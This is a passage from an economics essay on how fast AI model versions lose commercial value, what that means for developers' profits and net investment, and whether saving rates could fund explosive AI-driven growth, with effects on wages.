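| Fourth week | $100 million | 10% | $10 million |
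| A year later, after losing 91% of its share | $1,250 million | 0.86% | $11 million |
| A year later, after losing 96% of its share | $1,250 million | 0.4% | $5 million |

The 28 versions still on sale after a year had lost about 91% of their share, but the median one earned only 8% less than in its fourth week because the market had grown so fast. A version that lost the full 96% would keep about half its revenue. Developers cannot count on such rapid growth elsewhere. If the market had grown only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78%.

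The share is still the right measure of economic depreciation, because market growth raises the revenue of old and new versions alike. But a developer has to recover its costs in dollars and has little time to do so. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version with a 60% profit margin repays its development cost only if its annualized revenue reaches about three times that cost within a month of launch.

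OpenAI's GPT-5 probably did not repay its cost during its four months as the company's main model. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI earned $6 billion in that period and had about $2 billion left after paying for the computing that served users. The company had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. The comparison is rough, because the $6 billion includes revenue from OpenAI's other models and the research also helps later ones.

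Developers can still make money if revenue grows fast enough. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

### How typical are OpenRouter's customers?

OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who can switch models by changing one line of code. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use a model developer's own app. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to switch more slowly because they have to test a new model in their own systems. App users probably switch at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers, since the model developer usually makes a new model the default as soon as it comes out.

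Other evidence suggests that models have short commercial lives. Demirer and colleagues found that a model usually holds first place on OpenRouter for only a few months, and that none of the ten most-used models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. *The AI Colander*, an investor's blog post, reports that the share of new customers still using a model in the fifth month ranges from under 10% to about 40%.

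But many customers stay with older versions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) shows that old and new versions of open models are used side by side, and suggests that customers keep a version they have tested and adapted to their needs.

A version's share can also fall without any customer leaving it. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some releases mainly attract new users while others take demand from existing models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models, whose weights are not public, handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers handled 23%, although their total use was still growing.

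To check whether customers replace their models, Zhang and colleagues examined model use within 277 applications. A frontier version's share fell by about 5% a week within the applications that used it, compared with 7% on the whole marketplace. So most of the decline comes from customers switching, and the 96% rate seems a fair estimate for customers who can switch easily. It is probably much too high for companies that have built a model into their own systems.

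### What the developer keeps

When a model version becomes obsolete, its developer still has the data, methods and partly trained models that went into it. Zhang and colleagues treat these as a separate asset, the capability that a developer carries into its next versions.

They measured its depreciation by how quickly rivals catch up. Forty-seven releases clearly improved a developer's position relative to the average of the five leading developers. The lead from such a release shrank from 0.51 to 0.33 standard deviations of capability in six months. Their estimates of the continuous rate are mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 a year, so a developer loses 39 to 50% of its lead annually. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 0.17 to 1.42 around the main estimate of 0.74.

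The distinction greatly affects net investment. If spending on versions grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 to 1.0 a year and δ is 3.2, only 14 to 24% of that spending is net investment under the replacement formula used earlier.

According to Korinek and McKelvey's figures, US spending on AI computing grew 142% in 2025, a continuous growth rate of 0.88 per year.

| How the $110 billion of training and research depreciates | Net investment | Share of spending |
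|---|---|---|
| All of it builds versions (3.2 a year) | $24 billion | 22% |
| Half builds versions, half builds lasting capability (0.6 a year) | $45 billion | 41% |
| All of it at the official software rate (0.40 a year) | $76 billion | 69% |

No developer reports how it splits its spending between the two assets, so the true figure could be anywhere from the value in the first row to well above the value in the second.

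Hardware lives don't show how fast models lose value. With the official declining-balance factor, a six-year server life corresponds to a continuous depreciation rate of 0.28, so a model version loses value almost 12 times as fast as the servers. Estimates based on when developers withdraw their models also understate the loss. Zhang and colleagues found a median service life of 16 months for 141 models, but developers typically announced the withdrawal after 11 months, when a version had only 2.5% of its peak share left. Applying the official method to a 16-month life gives a yearly loss of 71% instead of 96%.

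### One developer's loss and society's gain

Suppose a company pays a developer $100 million a year for some work, and a year later a rival's new model can do the same work for $29 million, in line with the 71% fall in prices. If the company switches, the first developer loses $100 million of revenue. The company saves $71 million of that, and the rival receives the rest. If computing accounts for half of what each developer charges, the switch also frees $35.5 million worth of computing for other work.

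The first developer's model is now almost worthless, but the economy can do more than before. The gain may be even larger. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance and found that the price of AI output falls by 94% a year.

Replacing a model does use some of society's resources, because customers have to test the new one and the rival used scarce computing to train it. Several developers may also train similar models at the same time, mainly to take customers from one another. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit a better model takes from rivals is 74% of the benefit to customers that its developer cannot charge for, which implies that developers invest less in better models than would be best for society. They assume that rivals do not change their plans in response. The result also depends on a particular model of demand, and their data are not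 enough to determine how customers respond to prices.

### What a growth model should subtract

A growth model that counts the work AI can do should not subtract 96% of its trained AI models each year. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, software never improves, so no trained model becomes obsolete. *GATE* includes software improvements, so subtracting the value that old models lose would count the same progress twice, as with hardware.

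Training still uses up computing capacity in these models, because chips that train an AI model cannot do other work at the same time. If half of all computing goes to training, each digital worker needs twice as much hardware, which raises its cost from $15,000 to $30,000. The saving rate required for explosive growth then rises from 34% to 55% if compute loses 30% of its value a year and other capital loses 5%. If all capital loses only 5% a year, the required rate rises from 23% to 38%.

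These increases are larger than the effect of raising the depreciation rate of compute from 5% to 30%, but they don't account for the benefits of training. In *GATE*, software efficiency at first doubles in about a year. If developers have to use half their computing for training to sustain that pace, the better software makes up for the diverted computing within a year. After that, the economy has more digital workers than it would have had without training.

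The greater risk to growth is that developers stop paying for new models because each one earns money for such a short time. Better software would then arrive more slowly, although existing models would keep their value longer.

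## Whether people would save enough

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that explosive growth would take a saving rate of about 40% if all capital lost 30% of its value a year. They add that East Asian countries have saved that much, but give no figures.

Some individual countries have saved about 40% of their output or more. China saved about half of its output around 2010 and still saved more than 40% a decade later. Japan reached about 40% around 1970, near the end of its long boom, and later fell well below that. Singapore has saved more than 40% for long periods. The United States has saved a fifth or somewhat less in recent decades.

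Singapore lends much of its saving abroad instead of investing it at home, so it is a weak example of an economy turning 40% of its output into new capital. China is a better example because it has also invested more than 40% of its output at home. But much of that investment went into roads, factories and flats, which last for decades. If China's capital lost 5% of its value a year while the stock grew 10%, replacement took a third of its investment, compared with half in Erdil and Besiroglu's case.

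### From one country to the world

The world as a whole has nobody to lend to, so its saving must equal its investment. *GATE* uses a World Bank figure for gross world saving of about 27% of output. China produces roughly a sixth of that output. If China saves 43% of its output, other countries save about 24% of theirs on average, and they would have to raise that rate by about two thirds to bring world saving to 40% of output.

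Raising the share of output saved from 27% to 40% would take an extra $14 trillion a year at *GATE*'s starting world output of $110 trillion. That is about 17 times what the five largest AI spenders plan to invest in 2026. Consumption would at first fall by 18%.

The world may not need to go that far. With the digital-worker model's output of $1.51 per dollar of capital, a saving rate of 27% already gives fast growth:

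| Yearly depreciation | Growth at 27% saving |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Compute 30%, other capital 5% | 20% |
| All capital 30% | 11% |

Most present saving, however, already goes into replacing existing capital. *GATE* estimates the world's capital at $450 trillion by dividing yearly saving by a depreciation rate of 6%. This method assumes that all saving goes into replacement, so the stock does not grow. If the stock grows 3% a year, replacement takes two thirds of saving and only one third adds to the stock. To buy digital workers on a large scale, people would have to save more or let older buildings and machines run down.

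Letting ordinary capital run down is a realistic way to start, because the economy would at first have plenty of it for its digital workers. Once ordinary capital became scarce again, investment would have to cover both it and computing hardware.

### Letting people choose

The analysis so far assumes a fixed saving rate. In most growth theory, people choose how much to save, and they save more when the return on saving is higher.

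Suppose that someone gives up a dollar of consumption and buys capital with it. After a year the capital has produced X and lost δ, so the return is X − δ. Against this, people have two reasons to prefer consuming now:

- Impatience, ρ (rho), is the rate at which people discount later satisfaction simply because it comes later. At 5% a year, satisfaction a year from now counts for about 95% as much as the same satisfaction today.
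- Dislike of uneven consumption, η (eta), measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth to people as they get richer. With an η of 1.45, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar 63% less than before.

If consumption grows at a rate g, a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today by ρ + ηg. People keep adding to their saving until this equals the return:

X − δ = ρ + ηg

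Solving for g, and then using the growth formula g = sX − δ, gives growth and saving together:

g = (X − δ − ρ) ÷ η

s = (g + δ) ÷ X

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) derives the same rule for an economy in which machines can do every task. The 5% and 1.45 are *GATE*'s default values.

| Output per dollar of capital (X) | Yearly depreciation | Return after depreciation | Chosen saving rate | Growth |
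|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 0% | 151% | 67% | 101% |
| 1.51 | 30% | 121% | 73% | 80% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 50% | 62% | 31% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 20% | 81% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 30% | 57% | 17% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 0% | 89% | −3% |

With the high X from the digital-worker model, people choose to save far more than 40%, and a depreciation rate of 30% reduces growth by only about a fifth. With an X of 0.30, the same depreciation rate removes the whole return, and the economy slowly shrinks because impatient people no longer replace everything that wears out.

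The gross saving rate is a poor guide to growth. It is highest in the row where the economy shrinks, because gross saving includes replacement. At an X of 1.51, raising depreciation from zero to 30% lifts gross saving from 67% to 73% of output but lowers net saving from 67% to 53%. Growth depends on the return left after depreciation. With these preferences, explosive growth requires that return to be at least 48.5% a year (5% for impatience plus 1.45 times the 30% growth rate).

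This raises the ceiling on what a digital worker can cost. With saving fixed at 20% and no depreciation, the ceiling was $15,000. If people choose their saving by this rule, the ceiling is about $76,000 without depreciation and $38,000 if all capital depreciates by 30% a year.

The rule also changes the earlier example with Korinek and Suh's values, in which raising depreciation from 10% to 30% turned growth of 18% a year into a decline of 2%. That example kept the investment share at 56%, which is the share people would choose at 10% depreciation with an impatience of 4% and an η of 2. If they can choose again at 30% depreciation, they raise the share to 76%, and the economy grows by 8% a year.

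#### How much depends on η

No large economy has sustained a saving rate as high as 73%, which is a reason to doubt the rule or the values in it. Most of the doubt concerns η. *GATE* bases its value partly on a review of 2,735 estimates, whose average for the United States corresponds to an η of about 1.7. It uses a slightly lower number because people in richer countries seem more willing to shift consumption over time, and it lets users try anything from 1 to 6.

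| η | Chosen saving rate | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 116% |
| 1.45 | 73% | 80% |
| 1.7 | 65% | 68% |
| 3.8 | 40% | 30% |
| 6 | 33% | 19% |

(X is 1.51, impatience is 5% and all capital loses 30% a year.)

A saving rate of 40% corresponds to people who dislike uneven consumption more than twice as much as the average estimate implies. By this standard, the saving that Erdil and Besiroglu require is rather modest. But the estimates come from economies where returns were a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed how people behave when capital more than pays for itself within a year.

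The rule also describes a single household that lives forever, owns all the capital and knows the future. To go from today's saving rate to 73%, that household would immediately cut its consumption by almost two thirds. People who already spend nearly everything they earn on food and rent cannot do that, however high the return on saving.

### What *GATE*'s planner does

*GATE* applies the same kind of reasoning to a more detailed economy. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, new computing hardware, hardware research, software research and all other capital. The planner also divides computing between training AI and running it. A computer searches for the multi-decade plan that maximizes people's discounted satisfaction from consumption.

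The planner invests early and heavily. According to *GATE*'s published results, spending on computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. Much of this spending comes before AI produces comparable value, and part of it is diverted from ordinary investment. While AI is taking over tasks, growth is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, or roughly 6 to 60% a year.

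With the default settings, *GATE*'s planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against taking the results as precise predictions. If total investment stayed at 27% of output, only 7% would remain for all other investment, but replacing ordinary capital as it depreciates takes about 27% of output at the default values. The planner therefore has to save more by cutting consumption, let other capital shrink, or both.

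#### The price of expanding quickly

Such a plan is optimal even though *GATE* makes fast expansion very expensive. The prices given earlier for 30% growth (2.6 times the ordinary price with a 5% loss rate and 4.7 times with a 30% loss rate) are averages. With a 30% loss rate, the last units bought each year cost more than ten times the ordinary price.

The digital-worker model can be used to calculate how these prices would affect the required saving rate. The calculation assumes that other capital depreciates by 5% a year and keeps its ordinary price.

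| Cost per digital worker before the markup | Yearly loss of compute | Saving rate for 30% growth, ordinary price | Saving rate with *GATE*'s markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 5% | 23% | 46% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 34% | 99% |
| $5,600 | 5% | 12% | 23% |
| $5,600 | 30% | 17% | 50% |

When hardware is hard to produce quickly, raising the depreciation rate from 5% to 30% more than doubles the saving that people need. At $15,000 per digital worker, no society could save that much. This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that saving can pay for fast depreciation.

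But the markup is probably too high, given what buyers have paid for chips, and failure records show that the loss of computing is well below 30% a year. With a 5% annual loss and the cheaper digital worker, the required saving rate is below the world's current rate, even with the full markup.

#### Investors who are less certain

The basic version of *GATE* gives the planner perfect foresight. Real investors do not know whether AI will ever do all the tasks in the economy, and an optional part of the model adds this uncertainty. The planner starts with several possible paths, five by default. In one, AI automates everything, while in the others progress stalls earlier. The paths all look the same at first, so the planner can rule one out only after AI has passed the point where progress on that path would have stalled.

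Caution lowers or delays investment, which matters more for hardware that loses value quickly. A company that builds a data centre too early can wait for demand, but the chips inside lose much of their value in the meantime.

Another option covers research whose benefits go mostly to others. For example, a chip designer cannot charge for every improvement that its rivals copy. At the default setting, the planner chooses research spending as if only an eighth of it had any effect. Hardware and software then improve more slowly, so digital workers stay expensive for longer.

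### Where the extra saving would come from

*GATE* has no markets, so it cannot show how interest rates respond when AI companies try to raise money. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) includes this response. Its model has AI capital, which depreciates by 12% a year, and physical capital, which depreciates by 8%. It also has two generations: workers, who save for retirement, and retired people, who live off their savings. The country in the model cannot borrow abroad.

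A small improvement in AI raises the return on AI capital by about 0.43%. Interest rates also rise, and investors buy more AI capital. But total saving is fixed in the short run, so they invest less in physical capital, which shrinks for a while. Output rises by only about 0.11%, and the gain fades as the improvement wears off.

Longer lives have the opposite effect on interest rates. Workers who expect a longer retirement cut their consumption by about 0.2% and save the difference. Both kinds of capital grow, interest rates fall by about 0.2%, and output gradually rises by about 0.3%. An ageing population could therefore help to pay for an AI build-out, but the help would be small compared with the increase from 27% to 40%.

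The model is a poor guide to how much people would save at very high returns, because it assumes preferences that make workers save the same share of their potential income at any interest rate. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets people save less for the same retirement, and under these preferences the two effects cancel. The household in the previous rule, by contrast, saves most of its income when the return is 121%. Real behaviour is probably somewhere between these cases.

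In this model all new saving comes from people of working age, who live on wages and company profits. The model does not include full automation, but if AI pushed wages towards zero, working-age people would have little to save, however high the return. Growth would then depend on older owners reinvesting their income or passing on their wealth.

#### Who owns the capital

Erdil and Besiroglu think saving could rise if AI concentrates wealth among people who save a lot. Suppose owners of capital save 50% of their income and everyone else saves 5%. If owners receive 40% of all income, the country saves 23% of its income. If automation raises their share to 80%, the country saves 41%, even though neither group saves a larger share of its own income.

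That distribution is the easiest way to reach 40% saving, but voters could well decide to undo it. If the government took 30% of the owners' income and gave it to everyone else, the saving rate in this example would drop to 30%.

Taxes also lower people's return on saving. In the case with an X of 1.51 and 30% depreciation, a 40% tax on the return after depreciation would reduce growth from 80% to 47% a year and the chosen saving rate from 73% to 51%, assuming the government returns the revenue to the public.

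Whether owners can deduct depreciation from their taxable income matters a great deal when hardware is short-lived. Suppose a dollar of capital yields 50 cents and loses 30 cents in value, leaving a profit of 20 cents. If the owner can deduct the depreciation, a 40% tax takes 8 cents of that profit. Otherwise the tax applies to the full 50 cents and takes 20 cents, which is the entire profit.

#### Spending before the money arrives

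On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu also mention that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. Someone who expects their income to triple in five years might sell shares, borrow against a house or stop saving.

One person can do this, but the world cannot consume goods it has not yet made. If many people try, they bid up interest rates and leave less for chips and power stations. The rule for chosen saving already includes this effect through η, which is why saving is so much lower at an η of 6. But the rule assumes that everyone shares in the growth, and people who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more.

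China's experience suggests that expecting to get richer does not always stop people from saving. Its saving rate rose during decades when incomes grew at close to 10% a year. Families had other reasons to save, including limited public pensions and costly health care. Companies and the government also saved a lot.

### When automation outruns saving

Saving also determines how much an economy gains from being able to automate. Korinek and Suh describe an economy in which machines gradually become able to do harder tasks. If the economy has equal amounts of capital and labour, automating everything only doubles output because there are too few machines, but with ten times as much capital as labour, output rises elevenfold.

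Until there are enough machines to do all the tasks they are capable of, people compete with them for work. In the model, workers stay scarce and well paid as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below K ÷ (K + L), where K is capital and L is labour in comparable units. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this limit is 91% of tasks. Above the limit, a worker earns no more than a unit of capital.

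More saving raises the limit, while automation brings the economy closer to it. Korinek and Suh work out which effect prevails when people always have some tasks left and machines take over a fixed share of them each year. The answer depends on how that share compares with the growth rate that the saving rule produces. With their parameter values, this growth rate is 18% a year if capital depreciates by 10% a year, but 8% if it depreciates by 30%.

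| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth, 10% depreciation | Long-run wage growth, 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 6% |
| 6% | 12% | 4% |
| 10% | 16% | Wages fall, then stagnate |
| 20% | Wages fall, then stagnate | Wages fall, then stagnate |

When automation is slow, depreciation does not affect wage growth, because capital is plentiful. When automation proceeds at 10% a year, depreciation determines whether wages soar or collapse. Even if wages collapse, output keeps growing at the rate that saving allows, so fast depreciation could hurt workers much more than it hurts total output.

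Korinek and Suh simulate a burst of automation that takes over many tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, but people keep investing, and around the ninth year there is enough capital to make workers scarce again, after which wages rise. The simulation assumes 10% depreciation. At 30%, capital would accumulate more slowly and wages would recover later, if at all.

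The simulation treats everyone as one household that receives both wages and capital income, so the household can keep investing after wages collapse. Workers who own little capital could not do this, so the investment that eventually restores their wages would have to come from the owners of capital, who would be earning very high returns and have no particular need for wages to recover soon.
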